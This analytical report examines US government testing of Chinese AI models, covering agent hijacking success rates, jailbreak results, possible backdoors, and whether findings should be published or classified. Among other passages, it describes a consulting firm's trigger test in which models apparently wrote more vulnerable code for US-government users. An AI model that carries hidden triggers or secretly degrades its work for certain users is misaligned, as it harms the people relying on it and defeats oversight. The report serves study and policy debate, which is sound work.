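Chinese officials raise similar concerns about American models. In September, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen cited the models' capabilities but did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

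The table of contents lists a heading and page number for the classified annex but not its subject. The annex may contain the source of the reports about Zhipu's visitors, evidence about the models, or neither, so readers can't tell which public findings depend on it. The 2012 report on Huawei and ZTE also had a classified annex, and Huawei complained at the time that the committee had not backed up its concerns with evidence.

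### Can anyone check Finding 5?

Public hacking tests by CAISI and others support the first half of Finding 5, that the risks grow with the models' abilities. The chairmen added a case from South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cited, the attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case illustrates what a criminal can do with a capable model, but it isn't evidence for the second half of the finding, because the attack didn't depend on the model hiding anything from the person running it.

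The second half concerns behaviour that ordinary evaluations may miss. Nobody can refute that claim in general, since a model that passes every test might still have a backdoor that the tests didn't trigger. For example, if a backdoor responds to a phrase that occurs in one request in a million, a tester who tries 1,000 ordinary requests has about a 0.1% chance of triggering it.

More specific versions can be tested. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for many US agencies, gave eight coding tasks to five models, four of them Chinese. It varied the language, the apparent user and 27 possible triggers. Three of the four Chinese models repeatedly wrote more vulnerable code under some conditions, especially when the user seemed to work for the US government. A standard code review missed the flaws, but more thorough security testing found them. This is the kind of behaviour Finding 5 describes.

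The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs because of refusals. If a model refused some kinds of users more often than others, the remaining runs may not give a fair comparison. The design also allows 10,800 combinations of model, task, trigger, language and user, so the runs left most of them untested. Worse code for one group of users doesn't show that a developer planned it, since models can pick up odd associations from their training data.

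Other testers could use the downloaded weights to settle the narrower question of whether the model writes flawed code more often for some users than for others. They would change only the description of the user in the prompt and have someone check the code for flaws without knowing which description was used. If the model wrote flawed code 10% of the time for one user and 20% for the other, about 200 runs with each description would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The testers should also run the test on an American model to show whether the problem is particular to Chinese ones.

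Hartford's complaint about results that nobody can reproduce applies more strongly to these two documents than to CAISI's 2025 report, especially to the claims about Zhipu's visitors and the Chinese government's knowledge of distillation. The committees and agencies could reply that publishing the evidence would expose their sources. That is plausible for reports of who entered a building in Beijing, but it is a poor reason to withhold the results of a coding test on a public model.

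### Testing and threat information

The House report has 12 recommendations. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include systematic evaluation of Chinese models, limits on federal and critical-infrastructure use, an American open-weight programme, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The bill of materials would help with the problem in Finding 1. If a tester found that a version of Qwen wrote insecure code for certain users, a company with such a list could quickly see which of its products contain that version.

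Systematic evaluation could produce public reports, classified ones or both. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, while the Department of Energy ran a classified testing programme. Three days is very short, since CAISI and its British counterpart took a week to produce even a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. A first warning within 72 hours would have to rely on a few automated tests, with a fuller report later.

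The agencies had asked AI companies to share threat information, and CNAS also recommended that CISA issue alerts about Chinese AI systems and set up a centre where companies could exchange such information. The centre could circulate details that are too sensitive to publish but don't need classification, such as the payment patterns of suspected distillers. It would be less useful for warning about a flaw in a Chinese model that thousands of businesses have downloaded, because many of them would not be members.

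## Why publish, and whose aims it served

CAISI could have shared its findings on DeepSeek only with other agencies. The US government faces a similar choice whenever it discovers a software flaw. It can tell the maker, who can fix the flaw for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into other people's computers. Officials decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose criteria clearly favour publishing DeepSeek's weakness to hijacking.

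### A weakness that was hard to keep secret

The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw, for example to gather intelligence. The agencies weigh four main considerations:

- **Defence:** how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users can protect themselves.
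- **Operations:** how useful the flaw is to American spies, police or soldiers.
- **Industry:** how companies would react on learning that the government had known about the flaw.
- **Other countries:** how foreign partners would react.

Others could easily find DeepSeek's weakness to hijacking, because the weights are public and so are tools for testing it, such as AgentDojo. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, cites one test in which 77% of attempted hijackings worked on DeepSeek's R1, compared with 27% on OpenAI's o1-preview.

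The Chinese authorities had their own sources too. In July 2025, two months before CAISI's report, the state research institute CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two of them high-risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Lohn (2026), testifying to a congressional commission on China, was sure that the Chinese also knew of research by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike had found that a DeepSeek model wrote more vulnerable code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs.

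The strongest argument for keeping the weakness secret would have been that American spies could use it. More than 20 large Chinese state companies, including the oil company Sinopec, began integrating R1 within weeks of its release, according to CNAS. An agent that obeys hidden instructions could be a useful way into such a company. But CAISI published the success rates of its attacks without their wording, and the copies already in use remained as vulnerable as before. Publication mainly gave DeepSeek another reason to train its next model to resist such attacks.

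American businesses could download the same weights or rent the models from American cloud companies. A warning is useful to them only if they can act on it. A small company can often switch models, or require a person's approval before its agent sends email. Large organisations move more slowly. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A company can't act on the warning if its software supplier uses DeepSeek without disclosing it.

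### Where the comparison fails

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. A model's general weakness to hijacking probably wouldn't qualify, because outsiders can measure it themselves. Many different wordings can trigger it, unlike a typical software flaw, which is a specific mistake that a few people can keep secret.

Disclosing a flaw also normally leads to a fix, such as a Windows update from Microsoft. Downloaded weights don't receive updates this way, so telling DeepSeek privately would not have helped most current users.

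The argument for publishing the hijacking results doesn't settle what the government should do about a backdoor, because a backdoor could stay secret for years. Security teams have great difficulty finding a hidden trigger unless they know what to look for, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence.

A notice about a software flaw doesn't usually recommend a competitor, but CAISI's reports compare Chinese models with named American products, so they can affect sales as well as security. The case for disclosure explains why publishing did little harm, but not what officials hoped to gain.

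### Five possible aims

The AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate" but did not explain why. At least five aims are plausible, and each would lead to a somewhat different set of reports.

| Aim | What CAISI would publish | When | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning users | Hijacking and jailbreaking results for the most widely used models, with advice on protection | Before businesses adopt a model | Practical |
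| Promoting American products | Tests that American models win, and an American alternative to each Chinese model | When a Chinese model is in the news | Boastful |
| Preparing restrictions | Weaknesses that a ban or rule could cite | Before the ban or rule | Alarming |
| Building CAISI's standing | Difficult tests, detailed methods and some results that show independence | When the office's role or budget is in dispute | Cautious and technical |
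| Correcting developers' claims | Repeats of developers' own tests, for American as well as Chinese companies | Soon after a developer announces its scores | Neutral |

A publication can serve more than one aim, because the people who run the tests don't write the secretary's statements or choose the release date.

### Which models and which results

Alibaba's Qwen would have been an obvious model to test if CAISI mainly wanted to warn users. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face. Airbnb told the House committees that it uses customised Qwen models in an assistant for guests and hosts, which helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day (IANS). Hijacking matters for such an assistant because it reads messages from strangers.

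None of CAISI's six assessments focuses on a Qwen model, although the Kimi K2 censorship chart includes one for comparison. CAISI chose new and unusually capable models over the most widely used ones. It also left hijacking and jailbreaking tests out of its V4 Pro evaluation. It brought those tests back for GLM-5.2 in July, which fits the aim of warning users much better.

Promotion doesn't explain all the results either. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on most tests, and that known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. An office trying only to promote American models would have left out both findings. CAISI also had little to promote to buyers who wanted to run a model on their own machines. Its main comparisons for V4 Pro were with closed American models, and the House committees concluded in November that the US had no competitive open-weight alternative.

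These unfavourable findings make more sense if CAISI wanted to build a reputation for careful work or to check what developers claimed. The best example of such checking is the V4 Pro evaluation, which estimated a lag of eight months when DeepSeek's own scores suggested two. Developers often made no claims about security to check. CNAS found that the documents Chinese developers publish with their models describe security testing cursorily at best, so CAISI's hijacking results filled a gap.

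### The secretary's statements and the staff's text

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement on the 2025 DeepSeek report closely fits the promotion explanation. He responded similarly to the Kimi K3 assessment in July 2026, posting that the US continued to lead because it was home to the world's greatest innovators. The agencies' text was much more cautious.

K3 was well behind the best American models, but it took over a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts. A network's owner needs to know about the successful attack, and the American lead doesn't make the network safer. CNAS had argued in June that policymakers should ask what Chinese models can do, because rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. CAISI's text covered both K3's ranking and what it could do, but Lutnick's post was about the ranking.

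NIST released the GLM-5.2 findings without a statement from him. That assessment was the most favourable to a Chinese developer, so his silence is consistent with promotion. But the findings came out only six days before the K3 assessment, and one missing statement is weak evidence.

### Timing

The office tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, according to Daniel Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time. He wrote in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. The public report came out more than eight months after R1.

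This delay is evidence against any simple explanation of the department's aims. A warning or a boast would have had the largest audience in January, when R1 was on front pages around the world. R1 came out on the day President Trump took office, so the change of leadership may explain some of the delay, but not all of it.

CNAS complained in June 2026 that Commerce had released each of its three assessments weeks or months after finishing the work. That can't be true of the V4 Pro assessment, because DeepSeek released the model in late April and CAISI reported on it by 1 May. CAISI may have moved quickly to correct DeepSeek's scores while people were still discussing them. It may also have wanted to show its value, since it had just lost a director and the White House was considering giving much of its work to others.

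The most suggestive date is 17 July, when NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after CAISI finished it. Kimi K3 had come out the day before, and within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding ranking. Also on 17 July, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Officials may have wanted an American report out on the same day. But the report praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which made it a poor reply to Xi, and the delay may have been routine.

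The June order to stop publishing apparently covered Chinese models too, which is also hard to explain if promotion was the main aim. The administration could have exempted the Chinese assessments from the start instead of letting them resume in July.

### How CAISI treated American results

The assessments use American models as the standard that Chinese models have to meet. Some details are unflattering to the American models, such as the finding that GPT-5 had looked up answers to hacking puzzles online. But most of CAISI's tests under its agreements with American developers stayed private.

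If CAISI wanted to correct developers' claims in general, it would check American claims in public too. It has an ordinary reason to treat American companies differently, because they share unreleased models voluntarily and can stop. That reason doesn't apply to American open-weight models, which CAISI can download just as it can Chinese ones.

CNAS defends more scrutiny of Chinese models by arguing that American companies already publish extensive safety documents and allow outside testing. It also pointed out that, as of June, the UK AI Security Institute had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. This is a good argument for testing more Chinese models but a weaker one for keeping American results private, because a company's own documents can't replace an independent test.

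The evidence best supports the view that the technical reports were meant to build CAISI's standing and to check how capable Chinese models really were. Promotion explains Lutnick's statements well but the contents of the reports poorly. Warning users was clearly part of the purpose in September 2025 and July 2026, though it didn't determine which models CAISI tested. The case for the remaining aim, preparing restrictions, depends on whether anyone used the findings to restrict Chinese models.

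### Bans and procurement rules

Restrictions on DeepSeek began well before CAISI published anything. Texas, New York and Virginia had barred it from state government devices by mid-February 2025. Many Western and some Asian governments also banned their officials from using it, citing data privacy, according to Satter (2026). CAISI didn't test DeepSeek's app, so its results don't show whether that concern is justified.

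Congress acted 11 weeks after the DeepSeek report. The annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025 according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), contains two relevant provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises them:

- Section 1532 bars the Department of Defense from using or buying AI systems from DeepSeek, from its parent company High Flyer, or from China and three other countries. The secretary can grant exceptions, for example for research and testing.
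- Section 6604 tells the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

The wording of the ban doesn't fit the idea that CAISI was preparing the way for restrictions, although the timing does. According to the law firm Freshfields, the restrictions also apply to companies that use the banned AI while working on defence or intelligence contracts, and those companies have to investigate who developed and owns a system. The ban doesn't depend on hijacking or jailbreaking scores, so a Chinese model that resisted every attack would still need an exception. Members of Congress had also been calling DeepSeek a national security threat since April 2025, so they had reason to act without CAISI.

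The same act requires the Pentagon to set up its own team to develop a framework for assessing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no requirement that the Pentagon use CAISI's results.

CAISI has had a more direct role in civilian procurement. In March 2026, it signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys shared services for federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes how CAISI is to help test models on USAi, a platform where agencies try out and buy AI. CAISI is also to develop methods for checking a system's performance and security before and after an agency starts using it. The announcement doesn't mention Chinese models.

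GSA linked the agreement to "U.S. leadership in the global AI race", but its practical terms concern testing methods. It is better evidence that CAISI was making itself useful to other agencies than that it was building a case against Chinese products. The agreement could still affect DeepSeek as such a case would if agencies use the methods to reject a model that can be hijacked.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee used CAISI's work more directly. Their November report cited CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3, published two months earlier, in arguing for limits on federal use. They added that anyone can strip out the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. CAISI's staff may or may not have intended the ranking to support restrictions.

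### Selling American AI abroad

The State Department ran its own campaign against Chinese models. In April 2026, it ordered diplomats around the world to "warn of the risks" of models distilled from American ones, according to a diplomatic cable reported by Satter. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In February, Washington had announced plans to send "Tech Corps" volunteers to promote American models in developing countries, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*.

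CAISI's results would have suited a campaign to sell American AI abroad. A ministry choosing software has much more reason to care whether an agent will send its passwords to an attacker than whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI. But CNAS found in June that the Commerce Department had released its assessments without any diplomatic promotion, so if officials meant the reports to serve such a campaign, they made little use of them.

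American policy was also making American AI harder to sell abroad. In June, Remler described the industry as "frozen in place" after the government's decision on Anthropic, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to come to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least slightly, because governments increasingly wanted control over their own AI. A report that DeepSeek is easy to hijack doesn't address a country's fear of losing access to an American service.

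### No sign of slower adoption

There is no evidence that CAISI's publications slowed the adoption of Chinese models. The available figures point towards growth:

- In early 2026, the three most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, at prices up to 17 times lower than those of American rivals, according to CNAS.
- In August, seven of the ten most-used models there were Chinese open-weight models, according to Mozilla figures that Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, reported.
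- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs, as IANS reported.

Price is the most obvious reason to choose a Chinese model. Luong compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which cost $1.20 per million tokens, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which cost $4.81. The two had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index in January 2026. A company that spent $100,000 a month on GPT-5.2 could save about $75,000 of that by using the same number of tokens with Kimi. A warning about hijacking should not outweigh that saving for a company that only summarises its own documents.

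Cloud companies don't seem to have changed their practices either. According to Just Security, Microsoft was the only large provider to claim publicly that it had tested a Chinese model; Amazon and Google had made no such claim. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

The reports may have had an effect despite the growth. Adoption might have been even faster without them, and a company could have responded sensibly by keeping DeepSeek but removing its agent's access to email, which would not have changed the totals. A drop in DeepSeek's use in October 2025 while other Chinese models kept growing would have been a better sign that the warning worked, but none of these figures allows that comparison.

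### An assessment within 72 hours

CNAS argued that the reports had too little effect because they came late and irregularly. It proposed a 72-hour deadline for a public risk assessment, which would apply to upgrades such as R1-0528 as well as new model families. Classified or confidential parts would go to US agencies, and sometimes to allies, within 96 hours. The department would announce in advance a list of at least seven developers it covered, including Alibaba. Every assessment would test for hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship.

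CNAS answers the objection that three days is too short by arguing that even a preliminary assessment is better than leaving businesses with no independent one while they adopt the model. This argument is convincing for a standard hijacking test, which is largely automated, but less convincing for hacking tests, where a low score from a hurried set-up could give false reassurance.

If CAISI had to publish results from the same tests for every major model within three days, officials also couldn't hold a report until a convenient date, and they would have to explain why the censorship results were missing. This fixed schedule would require money. CNAS suggested $10–20 million a year for testing Chinese models.

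In August, Remler set out a longer plan in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. He argued that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. His plan has three stages:

1. CAISI tests Chinese models regularly and publishes the results, preferably together with allies.
2. NIST turns the tests into voluntary standards. Cloud companies adopt them first, and federal contracts later make them compulsory, as happened with NIST's rules on protecting sensitive government information.
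3. The Commerce Department uses the results to decide which models American companies may host and for which uses.

For the last stage, Remler pointed to a Commerce programme that restricts foreign technology. In 2024, the department banned software from the Russian company Kaspersky, regardless of how well it performed, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In 2025, it banned a whole category of Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. A ban like the one on Kaspersky would hardly need CAISI's tests, since it would depend on a developer's legal and political ties. Tests matter much more for a rule that distinguishes between models or uses, such as one that lets models summarise documents but not act as agents with access to a power company's network.

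### Whether a testing office can serve a trade rivalry

The opposing view is that a testing office loses credibility when its government uses the results against foreign competitors. Hartford accused CAISI of this in 2025. The introduction to a Chinese version of the CNAS report, 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), makes a similar complaint about American security warnings in general. It describes the "threats" as material for lobbying the US government to suppress China, and asks readers to treat the report critically.

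Remler replies that joint testing with allies would make it much harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions as protectionism. The Kimi K3 assessment showed that joint testing is practical, and Japan's later results on GLM-5.3 agreed with CAISI's. But an ally can only confirm that a score is correct, which doesn't explain why CAISI tested one company's model and not another's, or why the American results stayed private.

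The proposals also give critics grounds to object. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* ends by calling for the US to "go on offense against China's AI developers". It predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing standards that NIST hasn't written yet, even though GLM-5.2 had just withstood every known hijacking attack in CAISI's test. GLM-5.2 might still fail on biology or censorship, but a developer that reads this prediction has little reason to expect a fair test.

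Both of the CNAS-linked publications also overstate CAISI's censorship findings. CNAS claimed that each new and better Chinese model was moving closer to the party line, citing a rise from 9.3% for R1 to 25.7% for R1-0528 in Chinese. But DeepSeek's V3.1, released three months after R1-0528, scored only 12%. CAISI isn't responsible for how advocates use its numbers, though foreign readers may not distinguish its findings from the advocates' claims.

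A loss of credibility would make it harder for CAISI to test Chinese models before their release. If a bad result from CAISI could lead to a ban, a Chinese company would be foolish to offer it the early access that Z.ai gave its security partners, and CAISI would have to wait until anyone could download the model. Supporters of restrictions can answer that CAISI would lose only the early access, because it has always been able to test Chinese models without permission once the weights are out.

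Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* proposes instead that the same programme test all advanced models, American and Chinese, before and after release. Such a programme would be harder to call a trade weapon. Foreign developers could still refuse pre-release testing, and American companies might resist publication of their results. CAISI could start without either group's consent by running its hijacking and jailbreaking tests on American open-weight models and publishing each model's scores beside those of DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM.

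## Would publication survive an open conflict?

CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models only in peacetime, so no precedent settles this question. American and Chinese forces last fought a war against each other in Korea, where the fighting ended in 1953. Any answer about a new conflict, for example over Taiwan, has to rest on classification law, how the US government handled similar information in the past, and the events of 2026.

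### What the government may classify

Classification forbids the release of information to anyone without a security clearance and a need to know. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system. There is no sign that it has been replaced since. Executive orders govern almost all classified information except nuclear weapons secrets, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. A president could therefore rewrite most of the rules at the start of a war without asking Congress.

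Under the 2009 order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify, which comes from the president directly or by delegation.
2. The US government owns, produced or controls the information.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories.
4. The official determines that its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

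None of the conditions concerns the computer that produced the information, so CAISI's use of ordinary cloud-based processors to test V4 Pro wouldn't by itself prevent an official from classifying the results. Two of the categories fit CAISI's work well: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" relating to it. A hijacking rate describes a vulnerability, and a hacking score describes a capability.

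The US government's own test results can meet the second condition, but the model can't. DeepSeek produced and published the weights, so the government can't classify them. It also can't classify the results of a university that tests the same weights with its own money.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. If any laboratory can download V4 Pro and get the same score, an official has to explain what further harm publishing the government's score would do, and there is no good explanation for a mathematics score.

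Officials could have grounds to classify a weakness. The order lets them classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new and harmful. A published hijacking rate for DeepSeek does little damage by itself, and neither does a Chinese procurement notice that names DeepSeek. But a document that matched particular attacks with the military units running the model would be close to a target list.

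Work with allies is easier to classify because the order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information causes damage. If the British institute had shared its Kimi K3 results with CAISI in confidence, an American official would not have needed to show that releasing them would cause damage.

### Limits on secrecy

The order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal errors, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model was unwelcome to American companies, but that would have been an improper reason to classify it. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. If officials have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they must leave it unclassified.

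These limits are weaker than they look. The rule about doubt creates no right enforceable in court. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification standards*, officials don't have to write down the expected damage when they classify something, though they must be able to justify the decision in writing later. Courts have also been wary of second-guessing the executive branch on national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information*.

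A NIST tester who finds something that seems to need classification, but who lacks the authority to classify it, must protect the information and send it to an agency with that authority, which has 30 days to decide. In a long conflict, a classification guide would be quicker. A guide could, for instance, classify every weakness in a model that the Chinese military uses, and staff could then mark their own reports without asking each time. Most classification already works this way. In 2017, the last year for which the Knight First Amendment Institute gives figures, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions, while staff made 49 million based on earlier ones.

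A classified result could stay secret long after it stopped mattering. If the classifying official can't determine an earlier date for release, the default is ten years. Under that default, a report on DeepSeek V3.1 classified in September 2025 would have stayed secret until 2035, although DeepSeek released a much better model within eight months. Appeals are also slow. ISOO reported that the panel that hears them has more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because agencies missed their deadlines.

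CAISI's existing reports are fairly safe, because nobody could recall the copies people have already downloaded. Unpublished results have less protection, because the Commerce Department could classify them even after someone had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, if a senior official personally took part in the decision and the results met the usual conditions for classification.

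Under the order, if only a small part of a document is secret, officials should also put that part in a separate classified addendum whenever practicable, as the House committees did with an annex in November. A wartime report on a DeepSeek model could therefore publish the model's hijacking rate and put the successful attacks in a classified addendum.

### *Soviet Military Power*

The closest peacetime precedent is *Soviet Military Power*, a series of illustrated booklets that the Pentagon published between 1981 and 1991. It grew out of a secret briefing for NATO defence ministers, who wanted a version they could show the public. The booklets described Soviet missiles, tanks, ships and research in detail, with numbers and maps. The Pentagon replaced most of the satellite photographs with paintings so that Moscow couldn't judge how much the satellites captured.

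The counts of weapons already in service were broadly sound, but the claims about secret research were less reliable. Several editions presented lasers at the Sary Shagan test site in Kazakhstan as a possible threat to American satellites. An American delegation that visited in July 1989 found equipment far too weak for that. The Soviet government answered the first edition with its own booklet, *Whence the Threat to Peace*.

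A Chinese laboratory can rerun many of CAISI's tests, whereas a reader in 1985 couldn't inspect Sary Shagan. CAISI would therefore find it harder to exaggerate unnoticed, unless it relied on private tests.

### Intelligence on Russia before the invasion of Ukraine

In December 2021, US officials told the press that Russia was preparing an offensive against Ukraine with up to 175,000 troops. Over the following weeks they published further warnings, including one in February 2022 that Russia planned to film a fake attack as a pretext for war. They withheld their sources, and a State Department spokesman gave no evidence when a reporter pressed him for it.

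Russia invaded on 24 February, so the main warning was right. The film never appeared, either because the warning made it useless or because the intelligence was wrong. American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

This precedent shows that a government may publish more as a war approaches. But the US did not intend to send forces into Ukraine, so publishing Russia's plans did not put American soldiers at risk. In a crisis over Taiwan, officials might likewise announce that China was about to use a backdoor in a popular model, but they would have much more reason to be careful about revealing how they knew.

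### Captured equipment in the Second World War

In July 1942, the US Navy recovered a nearly intact Japanese Zero fighter from the Aleutian island of Akutan. Test pilots flew it that autumn and found that it rolled slowly at high speed and that its engine cut out when the pilot pushed the nose down sharply. Military intelligence sent the results to Allied pilots with advice on escaping a Zero. The findings were accurate, but historians disagree about how much they affected the air war.

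The Army handled German and Japanese ground weapons similarly. It described them to troops in a monthly *Intelligence Bulletin* marked "Restricted", then the lowest classification. The Army sometimes put morale ahead of accuracy. One training film assured soldiers that the bark of German machine guns was worse than their bite, although the guns fired much faster than American ones and were very dangerous.

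Civilians got the information they needed to protect themselves, such as drawings of enemy aircraft for volunteers who watched the sky. The Navy also exhibited a Japanese midget submarine, captured after the attack on Pearl Harbor, around the country to sell war bonds.

The wartime precedent suggests that CAISI's detailed results would go to the people fighting, while the public would get warnings and reassurance. Businesses that use DeepSeek or Kimi would be harder to reach than pilots were, because they aren't in a chain of command and the government doesn't know who many of them are.

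### Who would gain from each kind of finding

The effect of a conflict would depend on what CAISI had found. The last column of the table is a forecast.

| Finding | Who gains from publication in peace | Who gains in a conflict | Likely treatment in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Users who might take party claims for fact | The same users, and officials disputing China's account of the war | Published prominently |
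| Capability lag | Buyers and policymakers, and Chinese developers looking for a target | US officials if the lead is long, Chinese planners if it is short | Published selectively |
| Jailbreaking and hijacking | Businesses choosing a model, and developers able to retrain it | American users under attack, and the Chinese military if it uses the same model | Public warning without details |
| Hacking ability | Owners of computer networks | Network owners, and Chinese units choosing a model | Warnings with few scores |
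| Hidden malicious behaviour | Everyone who uses the model | Users, and Chinese intelligence if it learns what the US can detect | Depends on who already knows |

Censorship results would be the easiest to publish. China would gain nothing by learning that DeepSeek repeats the party's line, and American officials would want people to distrust the model's account of the fighting. The results might be less reliable, though, because CAISI's staff would have to decide which Chinese claims about the war were talking points while neither government was giving honest casualty figures.

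A capability estimate is more awkward to publish because it also reveals how the US government rates its own position. Officials would be tempted to publish an estimate that Chinese models lag by eight months and withhold one that they lag by two months. If readers knew this, they would take a missing report as bad news, and the published estimates would be less useful.

A war would strengthen the case for warning people about a model's hacking ability. Senator Budd was already worried in June about foreign governments using malicious prompts or poisoned data to disrupt American infrastructure. A small power company needs to know whether a model that anyone can download can take over a network like its own, but it doesn't need the exact score or an American model's result on the same test.

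The government can warn people without publishing a full report. The White House order of June 2026 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that would work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. The department can use such a directive to make agencies stop using a product without giving them the evidence, as it did with Kaspersky's software in 2017.

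The case for publishing a hidden behaviour depends chiefly on whether someone put it there on purpose. If a Chinese agency planted a backdoor, it already knows about the weakness, so secrecy mainly gives the US time to watch. In a war, the agency could trigger the backdoor at any moment, so the US would need to issue a warning immediately if American hospitals were running the model. If the behaviour is an accident of training, the Chinese military may not know that its own copy has it, and secrecy preserves a weakness that US forces might use.

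### When both sides use the same model

The US government has reason to warn Americans about a weakness in a model they use, but also to keep that weakness secret if the Chinese military uses the same model. Both groups can use the same model when its weights are public. American companies use DeepSeek's models widely, and a Chinese military notice from July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility.

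The choice can be put as a simple comparison. Publishing is worthwhile if

B > p × V

where B is the harm that a warning prevents among American users, V is the value of the weakness to American forces, and p is the probability that publication leads the Chinese military to fix something it would otherwise have left alone.

Suppose a warning about hijacking prevents $10 million of damage in peacetime, and the weakness is worth $20 million to American spies. Hijacking is a well-known problem that China tests for on its own, so p might be only 5%. The expected loss from publishing is then $1 million, so the warning is clearly worth publishing.

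In a war, the same weakness might be worth $1 billion. With p at 5%, the expected loss from publishing would be $50 million, more than the $10 million benefit, so officials might keep even a familiar weakness secret. But Chinese hackers would also be attacking American users by then, and if that raised the benefit of a warning to $100 million, publishing would again be the better choice. If the weakness were obscure and p were 80%, the expected loss would be $800 million, and officials would keep the weakness secret unless it put a great many Americans at risk.

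The numbers are invented, but they show why asking whether the Chinese military uses a model isn't enough. Publication does military harm only if China learns something new from it and can act on it. V may also be smaller than it seems. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, such as an agent's permissions and the isolated environment it runs in. If a Chinese unit has retrained its copy or cut it off from outside messages, a test of the public weights reveals little about whether anyone could hijack that copy.

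Britain and Germany faced a similar problem with radar. By 1942, both had discovered that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft could blind it. Each side held the method back for fear that the other would copy it, until the British used it over Hamburg in July 1943. Both governments could keep the secret because only a few people needed to know. A weakness in a popular AI model is harder to keep secret because the people who need the warning are spread across thousands of companies.

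A private warning would solve the problem only briefly. If the government warned 100 companies and each independently had a 1% chance of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Officials could still use the delay to prepare a filter or a retrained copy of the model, then publish the flaw and the fix together. The Chinese military would learn of the flaw too, but American users would have had a head start.

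Congress or the president might also ban Chinese models when fighting began. A ban would weaken the case for publication by leaving fewer Americans to warn, but only gradually, since a large company can need months to replace a model. Public warnings would be needed most in those first months, when the pressure for secrecy would also be strong.

### What 2026 suggests about speed and exceptions

The June halt is good evidence that publication can stop quickly. The press reported it a week after the executive order on testing, and officials apparently didn't need to classify anything. In a war, they would have a much stronger reason to halt publication and could do it the same way on the first day.

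The halt is weaker evidence about officials' motives. Because it grew out of a dispute between agencies, it doesn't show that officials had weighed the value of warning Americans about DeepSeek against that of secrecy.

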